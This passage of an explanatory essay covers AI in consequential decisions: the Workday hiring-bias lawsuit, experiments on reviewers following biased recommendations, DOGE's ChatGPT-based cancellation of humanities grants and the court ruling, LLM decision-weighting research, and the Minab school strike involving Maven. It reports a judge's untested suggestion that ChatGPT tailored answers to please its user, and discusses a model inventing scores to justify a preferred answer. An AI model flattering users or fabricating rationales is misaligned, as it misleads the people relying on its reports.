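On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly denied Workday's request to dismiss a further version of the complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act and the federal disability statute continue, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California law shouldn't apply to people seeking jobs in other states. The plaintiffs answered that Workday designed, trained and ran the software at its California headquarters, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly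 Wire*. Lin found this sufficient for now. If the plaintiffs' argument holds up, a vendor could face one state's law for decisions that its software influences across the country.

Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The company also says that its technology assesses only job qualifications, not race, age or disability. Even if that is true, it may not answer the disparate-impact claim, because the plaintiffs allege that the software uses indicators such as employment gaps, which may be more common among people who have been ill.

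A disparity alone would not make Workday liable, because the age statute allows practices based on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have also held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under that statute, so a higher court could end the age claim without ruling on Workday's software. The June ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and the case had not reached a verdict.

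California also adopted a law in 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. It doesn't help applicants such as Mobley, who never got the job. Like Medicare's rule on predicted stays, it may also achieve little if a manager can simply approve whatever the software recommends. But a manager is better placed to disagree than a recruiter, because the manager has usually seen the worker's performance, while a recruiter may know only what is in the application.

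### Reviewers with biased recommendations

Workday's argument that employers stay in control would be stronger if recruiters corrected biased recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Across 1,526 hiring scenarios covering 16 occupations, 528 participants picked three of five candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. The CVs indicated race through names and memberships.

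Participants chose applicants from each racial group at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations favoured no race. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose applicants from that group up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

These participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI's bias never meant choosing a worse one. This made the bias unusually hard to resist, and it also means that following the AI was not clearly automation bias. A single shortlist can't reveal a preference, since choosing three of four qualified people, two from each group, always produces a two-to-one split. An auditor would have to compare records of many decisions to detect the preference, which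 a recruiter filling one vacancy can't do.

Professionals did not do much better in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the study, 1,400 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the effect of participants' own prejudices. In later interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

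The same tendency to follow recommendations can help when the recommendations are good. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci had evaluators assess applicants for technology jobs. Without AI scores, the evaluators rated women lower than men, and showing them the scores closed the gap. The researchers calculate that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less diversity than recruitment without it. The experiments therefore don't support removing software from hiring in general, but they suggest that a biased tool will usually lead to biased choices, even with a person in charge.

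Both results differ from the field evidence in Allegheny County, where staff who could see a family's records partly corrected for wrong scores. Participants in the hiring experiments had little information beyond what the recommendation was already based on.

### People and AI together

The best-known summary of research on how well people and AI perform together is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. These losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

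Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to produce worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

These averages are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments used AI from before mid-2023 and measured performance rather than fairness. They also don't cover every way of dividing work between people and AI. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more stayed for at least a month.

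Here the AI gathered information for the recruiters instead of telling them whom to prefer. This may be why it worked well, although the trial didn't compare it with an AI that ranked applicants. The trial covered customer service jobs, so the result may not apply to jobs that need a longer interview.

### Judging first, explanations and hidden ranks

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people decided how to replace ingredients in meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. They compared ordinary explanations with three designs that made people think first, one of which required an initial decision. The three designs reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped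 most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

In hiring, the larger drawback of judging first is the time it takes. If reading an application takes six minutes, forming an opinion on 50 applicants takes five hours. All 600 who met the mandatory requirements would take 60 hours, and employers usually buy the software to avoid that work. Judging first is therefore practical after the cut-off, but by then it can't help anyone the software has already excluded.

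A simpler intervention had a smaller benefit. In the University of Washington experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking it first made participants 13% more likely to select people who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last in someone who screens applicants every day.

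There is less evidence that explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that provided them and those that didn't. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested how they affect bias by asking participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and the words that had influenced it. The explanations didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants overrode stereotyped recommendations more often when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, but were more willing to accept stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. An explanation could therefore make a tool that discriminates through employment gaps look more reasonable than it is.

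Employers could also hide the rank by giving the recruiter the 50 applications in random order, without scores. The best evidence for this comes from outside hiring. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Ursu used data from a travel site that had shown some customers hotels in random order. A hotel's position strongly affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. If recruiters behave similarly, hiding the rank matters most when they stop reading partway down the list.

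But hiding the rank also does the most harm in that case. Suppose a recruiter has time to read only 20 of 50 applications, and the ten best applicants are ranked in the first ten places. She would see all ten if she read in ranked order, but only about four if she read in random order. Hiding the rank is worth this loss only if the ranking is bad enough, and the employer may not know whether it is.

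Neither hiding the rank nor asking for an initial judgement helps the 550 people below the cut-off. An employer could reserve five of the 50 places for applicants drawn at random from those 550. Each would have less than a 1% chance of being drawn, so this would do little for any one of them. Over 100 similar vacancies, however, recruiters would read 500 applications that the software had rejected, and could find out how many deserved an interview. The five lowest-ranked applicants on each shortlist would lose their places.

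Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a hiring algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using a large company's recruitment records. The algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were less certain, so that the company could learn from interviewing them. It chose a more diverse group for interview than the company's existing practice did, and a larger share of them were good enough to hire. A conventional algorithm trained on the same records also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

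## Selecting humanities grants for termination with ChatGPT

In March 2025, two US government employees used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, to check whether humanities grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They did not define DEI, whereas employers that use Workday's tools tell the software what job they want to fill. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, US District Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what the two employees did.

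Both men worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created within his executive office that January. In the first three days of April, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients got letters ending their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that Congress founded in 1965. The grants were worth over $100 million.

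The administration wanted to spend less and to stop funding work it associated with DEI. These aims conflicted with the value of the projects and with commitments to people who had rearranged their lives to do them. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, says she had to take leave from her teaching job as a condition of a $60,000 fellowship. The government cancelled the rest of the fellowship three months into the year.

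### From short descriptions to a cancellation list

Executive orders had required agencies to end funding for DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff therefore rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, by how closely they related to these subjects.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had managed grants or judged humanities research, and neither had worked in government before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

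Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer "factually in less than 120 characters", beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He later testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood DEI. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or the NEH's reviews of them.

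Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined the results with the staff ratings. The lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox that a project should keep its money if the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the termination letters from an account outside the NEH, with McDonald's typed signature, which DOGE staff had added with his permission.

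The lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel, and DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government ended because the process had marked them as DEI, so it must have ended several hundred others without that label. A project therefore had little protection even if ChatGPT answered that it was not DEI. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. ChatGPT may have influenced the reasons recorded for ending grants more than the choice of which grants to end.

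### What ChatGPT classed as DEI

One grant supported a history called *How the City Became Plastic*, about how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced officials and affected waste management and infrastructure codes. Nothing in the explanation concerned a disadvantaged group or anything else people usually mean by DEI. The explanation also exceeded Fox's length limit, at more than 170 characters.

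Another grant would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitise deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT answered yes because preserving the recordings would share "valuable cultural heritage". That reasoning would apply to almost any archive, yet DOGE's list of grants to keep included those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

ChatGPT gave different answers for two grants involving veterans. One would have funded discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan, and ChatGPT answered yes because the project recognised their contributions. The other would have funded discussions of war literature among veterans and serving members of the military, with separate forums for residents of West Texas, and ChatGPT answered no because the project "focuses on veterans". Both projects focused on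 veterans, so the Chinese American participants seem to have made the difference.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it. The words "at all" could explain many of the answers by themselves. Fox could have checked by asking whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI and counting the answers that contradicted the first set.

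### What the NEH normally considers

An application to the NEH usually goes to a panel of expert reviewers, then to staff, and then to the National Council on the Humanities. The President appoints the Council's 26 private members for their knowledge of or commitment to the humanities. The chair makes the final decision and follows the Council's advice more than 90% of the time, according to Adam Wolfson, who succeeded McDonald as acting chair. Wolfson could recall only a couple of cancelled grants in his about two decades at the agency, and the examples he remembered involved recipients who had not kept to the terms.

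The table compares the criteria in the NEH's founding law and past practice with DOGE's treatment of them.

| Criterion | The NEH's law and normal practice | DOGE's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly and cultural significance | Experts, staff and the Council evaluate the proposal | Nobody evaluated it |
| Reflecting the country's diversity, including minority, rural and tribal cultures | A purpose of the grants | Often a reason to cancel |
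| Scholars and institutions that are traditionally underrepresented | The chair must give them "particular regard" | Often a reason to cancel |
| Reaching people who lack such programmes because of location or income | A purpose of the grants | Nobody considered it |
| Keeping to the terms of the grant | The usual issue in ending one | Nobody checked, though letters alleged a failure to comply |
| Which administration awarded the grant | No role | A reason to review it for cancellation |

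DOGE needed some way to compare projects to decide which grants to cancel and which to keep, although ending grants is a different task from awarding them. The NEH's experts had already judged these projects worth funding, and repeating the whole process for more than 1,400 of them would have taken far longer than the 30 days that another executive order allowed.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

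If the aim was to save money, the choice of grants should have depended on how much each cancellation would save and how much earlier spending it would waste. William Goldstein had already received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer. Cancelling it saved $10,000 and endangered the book that the earlier payments had supported. Elizabeth Kadetsky's $60,000 grant, for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, had not yet begun, so cancelling it saved the full $60,000 and put no earlier spending at risk. Cavanaugh said that he and Fox did look at grant amounts and whether any money was left, but ChatGPT's answer was based on neither.

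The question also didn't measure how closely a project related to DEI. A whaling museum got a yes because it planned an "inclusive" exhibition, and that counted as much as a yes for a project entirely about racial equality. The question didn't separate support from criticism either, so a book attacking DEI would count as related to it just as much as a book defending it.

A decision can rest on a single criterion only if that criterion is clear and important enough to outweigh everything else. For example, an agency could reasonably cancel every grant whose recipient had stolen the money, however good the research was. But Fox left ChatGPT to interpret the criterion for these grants, possibly in a different way each time.

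Without a definition, it is also hard to show that an answer is wrong. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that this was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race", while McDonald disagreed. With a written definition, they could have checked who was right. They could also have classified 50 grants by hand and counted how many ChatGPT got wrong.

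### The ruling and the government's arguments

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the scholars and associations without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that they exceeded DOGE's legal powers.

**Viewpoint discrimination.** The government may choose its own message, but when it funds private speech it generally may not penalise speakers for their opinions. McMahon held that NEH grants fund private speech, since authors own their work and the NEH's terms call for a notice that the work doesn't necessarily represent the agency's views. The government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech, and that the Supreme Court has upheld limits on what federal programmes fund. McMahon answered that Congress had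 set the limits in those cases, whereas it had told the NEH to support some of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. She accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. She also held that ending grants because they dated from the Biden administration punished a perceived political association.

The finding about viewpoint is open to some question, because a project can relate to DEI without taking a position on it. But two statements are better evidence of hostility to a viewpoint than the prompt is. DOGE had announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", and Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep.

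On equal protection, the government argued that it had not classified grants by protected characteristics, and that it had legitimate aims such as rewarding merit, ending preferential treatment and reducing waste. McMahon pointed to Fox's search terms and to hundreds of rationales that depended on a project's connection to a race, religion or sex. The government must meet a very demanding test to justify racial classifications, but she found that the classifications in this case would fail even the most lenient test. Nobody at DOGE had compared the merit of the projects, and a study of Black history is not wasteful merely because it concerns Black people.

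**Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power to award grants to the NEH's chair, not to DOGE. A federal regulation lets agencies end grants that no longer serve their priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". The government said that DOGE had only advised, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon found McDonald's claim incompatible with his own email and with his inability to explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. DOGE's practical control was decisive, even though McDonald's name was on the letters.

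The government also argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to reverse a decision. This may be its best argument. In a 2025 emergency order about health research grants, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided the outcome, thought a district court probably lacked jurisdiction over the terminations themselves. McMahon distinguished that case because it arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, while the claims she decided rested on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers.

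### Why the government couldn't blame ChatGPT

The government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT, and said Fox had used it only to draw out the context of each grant. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". This argument has some merit in principle, since an official who uses a chatbot to find files and then reads them carefully still makes the decision.

But McMahon found no evidence that Fox had done anything like that. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also defended several of the answers under oath. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI because it was "specifically focused on Jewish cultures" and on women's voices.

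McMahon concluded that AI-generated classifications become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them in its official actions. She compared blaming ChatGPT to a lawyer blaming software for invented citations in a filing. Fox's ignorance of what ChatGPT meant by DEI was no defence either. Thompson argues that ignorance excuses only people who were not negligent. Fox could have given ChatGPT a definition.

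The reasoning would hold even if ChatGPT had identified every DEI project correctly, because the government would still have ended grants over the views it associated with them. Better software would not have helped the Holocaust documentary. It would have kept the DEI label off the Boston Pops tapes, but DOGE might have cancelled that grant anyway.

In the SCHUFA case, the court had to decide whether the company that supplied a score had made a decision. Nobody sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, over the NEH grants, and McMahon only had to decide whether the government could disown answers it had requested and used. So her ruling doesn't settle whether a developer could also be responsible.

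The court learned about ChatGPT only because McMahon ordered the government to add to the record. The government had first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none mentioned AI. After the order, it produced about 3,700 more. The spreadsheets then showed the reason attached to each grant, which helped the plaintiffs prove their case. An official who had chosen the same grants without writing anything down would have been harder to hold to account.

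### The remedy

McMahon permanently barred the government from "enforcing, implementing, or giving any effect to" the terminations (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The government also may not reallocate the money, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the government had to withdraw the termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately.

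The ruling is a substantial victory, but a scholar who turned down other work in 2025 can't recover the lost time. Grantees may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims to get money they are owed. The ruling imposes no personal penalty on Fox or Cavanaugh because the plaintiffs sued them only in their official capacities.

When McMahon ruled, the associations were already pursuing a separate appeal against her 2025 dismissal of their challenge to the closure of NEH offices and programmes. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) said that an appeals court would hear arguments on 29 May 2026. It also mentioned McDonald's recent nomination as the NEH's chair. If the government challenges the May ruling, a higher court would have to settle the question of jurisdiction before ruling on the use of ChatGPT.

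### Making a language model state its weights

A possible remedy for undefined criteria is to make the model state its criteria and weights. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) tried this in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*. In this process, the model names several criteria, compares them in pairs to derive their weights, scores each option on each criterion, and chooses the option with the highest weighted sum.

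The researchers tested several versions. One gave the model all the instructions at once, and another led it through three steps in a conversation. A third divided the work among "agents", copies of the model with different tasks. One agent summarised the problem, and others chose the criteria, set the weights and made the decision. In a variant of this third version, software created the agents to suit each problem.

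For comparison, ten pairs of law students applied the same method to legal questions from an existing benchmark. Each pair worked on two of five groups of questions, producing 20 sets of criteria and weights. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of these sets as invalid or inconsistent despite the students' training. They kept 60 questions.

Han and colleagues measured consistency with a ratio that compares the contradictions in a set of judgements with those in random answers. Analysts usually accept a ratio below 0.1. If someone says that criterion A matters twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, then A should matter six times as much as C. If she says five times, the ratio is only about 0.003. If she instead says that C matters twice as much as A, her judgements are circular and the ratio is about 0.63. The student sets that passed had ratios such as 0.04 and 0.07. Han and colleagues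 also cite a 2023 study by Doe and Liu in which ChatGPT's answers looked plausible but often failed the consistency requirements.

With ordinary prompting, the four models answered between 68.3% and 73.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73.3% to 78.3% with the full instructions, and to 81.7% with automatically created agents. Mistral and Llama 3 became notably less accurate with the full instructions and in the three-step conversation, and Qwen2.5 changed little. All four are small models that newer ones have far surpassed, so the results may not apply to current systems.

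The best improvement is also small in absolute terms, at about five more correct answers on 60 questions, and could partly be luck. These questions have accepted answers, unlike a choice between a biography and a museum exhibition, so a model could become better at legal classification without becoming any better at weighing one good against another.

### Whether the stated weights drove the answer

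When a person works through the analytic hierarchy process with a calculator, the weights and scores determine the result. A language model that writes the weights, scores and answer itself could instead be biased towards one option from the start and generate numbers that support it.

The fuel depot example shows how easy this would be. With a weight of 0.4 on cost, site B beats site A by 0.68 to 0.60. A model that favoured A could state the same weights but give A a safety score of 0.54 instead of 0.40, and A would win by 0.684 to 0.680. The arithmetic would be correct and the weights consistent, but the preference for A would have produced A's higher safety score.

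Han and colleagues' design offers some protection, because the model must state its criteria and weights before deciding. But it receives the options before it generates the criteria, so it could produce criteria that suit an answer it was already likely to give. In the version with several agents, the model writes the final explanation only after receiving the chosen option.

Accuracy and consistency don't show whether the weights affect the answer, because a model could reach the right answer in another way and then write down weights that fit it. A better test is to change the weights and see whether the answer changes as the weighted sum predicts. If the depot model still picks A when someone lowers the weight on cost from 0.6 to 0.4 and leaves the scores alone, the weights do not determine its choice. A safer design would have the model score each site separately, before it is given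 the weights or the other sites, and have ordinary software compute the weighted sum. The weights would then necessarily affect the result, though the scores could still be biased.

Fox's prompt instead required "Yes." or "No." first and the explanation second. A language model writes in order, so unless ChatGPT had reasoned in hidden text beforehand, the explanation could not have influenced the answer. We therefore can't tell from the "DEI Rationale" column why ChatGPT classified the plastics history as it did. The column was still good evidence against the government, because the court had to establish why DOGE cancelled the grants, and DOGE had adopted those explanations as its own.

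## Target recommendations and the Minab school strike

A missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The US military was using AI software to help select targets. By late November it had not published its investigation of the strike, and most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and the families of the dead. The public has no record like the thousands of documents the government had to hand over in the DOGE case, which let Judge McMahon establish what DOGE did with ChatGPT's answers.

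Counts of the dead differ, but most were children on any of them. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives Airwars' full range as 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156, down from an earlier 168. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an Iranian claim of at least 175.

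### What the Maven Smart System does

The American company Palantir makes the software, the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts plans of attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and that it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

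Maven incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of what Claude does differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Pentagon has not published the criteria or weights behind the rankings, so outsiders can't examine them as they can those behind the lung score.

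The military has used this technology for some years. In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer then said that machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about individual strikes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026, and that a Pentagon official put the number at over 100,000 in September.

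Under US doctrine, a commander decides which targets to prioritise and whether to strike them. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that people keep final authority over what to attack and when. By that description, Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets, and warns that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The distinction matters for Minab because software that ranks targets well will still rank a school highly if the intelligence describes it as part of an important naval base. It also makes the common criticism that Maven is bad at identifying objects less relevant. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60%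 of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and nobody needed software to spot the building in Minab, because US databases had listed it for years.

### Military value, speed and the protection of civilians

Military planners want to hit the most important targets before the enemy can move or hide them, but they are also supposed to protect civilians. The law of war resolves part of this conflict by ruling some targets out. Armed forces may attack only military objectives, so an ordinary school is never a lawful target, much as the depot agency could exclude any site below a minimum safety score. Even when a target is lawful, commanders must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule requires commanders to weigh harm against advantage, but it doesn't specify how many deaths a given advantage can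 justify.

Both rules depend on an accurate description of the target, so one wrong database entry can defeat both. If a database lists a school as a naval building, the exclusion doesn't apply, and planners will expect few civilian deaths when they weigh harm against advantage.

The law therefore also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't, as Human Rights Watch explains. How much checking is feasible depends partly on how fast the attacker chooses to go. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley said that Maven helped it strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

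Suppose that ten of 1,000 records describe a civilian site as military, and that rechecking a record takes an hour and catches 80% of such errors. Rechecking every record would take 1,000 hours and prevent eight wrong strikes on average. If 300 of the records are marked as out of date and include all ten errors, rechecking only those would prevent just as many wrong strikes in 300 hours, which thirty analysts could complete in ten. The numbers are invented, but they show how a military can check its most doubtful targets without slowing down an entire campaign.

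Delay also matters more for some targets than for others. A missile launcher may move within the hour, while a building on a naval base will still be there the next day. Striking the building on the first day had some military value, since surprise would catch people and equipment inside. But it is harder to see why the strike on this particular building could not have waited for a check.

### How the school stayed on record as a naval base

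The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

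At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that not enough intelligence and military staff learned of the discovery.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

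The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to preliminary findings, Central Command officers created the strike coordinates using outdated DIA data. According to The Decoder, the Times also reported that the images the officers used were seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, several years after the wall and entrances had appeared, and a reviewer could have found the school even in those images by comparing them with older ones.

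On the morning of the strike, school staff learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran and started calling parents to collect their children. Many of the children were still waiting when at least two missiles hit the school.

### Checks before the strike

The fullest account of how the target passed through review comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. According to The New Indian Express's summary, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The table shows what sources report about the checks that might have caught the error.

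| Check | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Review by intelligence, imagery, targeting and legal staff | They reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high | The New Indian Express |
| Review by Central Command's civilian-harm team | Nobody on the team reviewed the site | The New Indian Express |
| Comparison with the list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites | A former Pentagon official called the list out of date | Associated Press |
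| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | Not established | The Decoder |
| Software comparison of old and new satellite images | Not established | Albergotti |

The Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm team from ten people to one. It had also cut about 90% of the staff of a civilian-protection office that Congress had created, according to Military Times. The office's purpose was to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating the lists of protected sites. A full team might still have missed the school, since it would have had the same few days to review the same 1,000 targets. But unlike most of the other reviewers, who were looking at a naval base, its members would have been looking for civilians.

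The value of multiple reviews depends on whether the reviewers use separate evidence. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80% chance of noticing a wrong record. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. If they all read the same entry and look at the same image, they will tend to miss the same errors, and in the worst case all five will miss it one time in five. In Allegheny County, staff partly made up for wrong scores because they could open the family's file. The reviewers at Central Command could presumably have searched for the school online, but they had little time and apparently no reason to doubt the record.

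Cohen writes in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform as repeated requests to verify the intelligence again.

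This may be consistent with Bloomberg's finding that confidence stayed high. An alert that a record is old doesn't show that the site is now a school, and a commander may reason, probably correctly, that most old records about military bases are still right. But if 99% of 1,000 records are right, ten are wrong, and a commander who approves all 1,000 without further checks should expect to hit some of those ten.

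### Outdated data and overreliance on AI

The accounts available in March blamed people and their databases. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argued that AI probably would not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

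Bloomberg reported in September that investigators had identified heavy dependence on AI as one contributor to the Minab school strike, alongside faulty intelligence and old images, according to Hindustan Times. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

The two accounts are compatible. The record was wrong because people had not updated it, and the error may have gone uncorrected partly because some of them thought the software would catch it. Automation bias can include treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Albergotti's argument shows that software could have found the school, and that capability may have led staff to assume Maven was looking for it.

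But if CNN's account is right, commanders overrode relevant warnings from software, and in that respect relied on it too little. It is unclear whether those warnings appeared in Maven, or whether the people who saw them were the ones who expected Maven to find errors. The unpublished report could presumably clear up both points.

Maven's part in selecting the site is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. The longer summaries in The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times omit this, and The New Indian Express cautions that Maven's exact contribution remains contested. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and nobody seems to dispute that.

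The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviews missed the mistake because the databases still listed the embassy's old address, so outdated records can mislead human reviewers even when they work more slowly. But the CIA proposed only that one target in the 1999 campaign, whereas Central Command was preparing more than 1,000. Software that enables more strikes increases the number of errors even if the error rate stays the same, and shorter reviews may also raise the rate.

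### Who has answered for the strike

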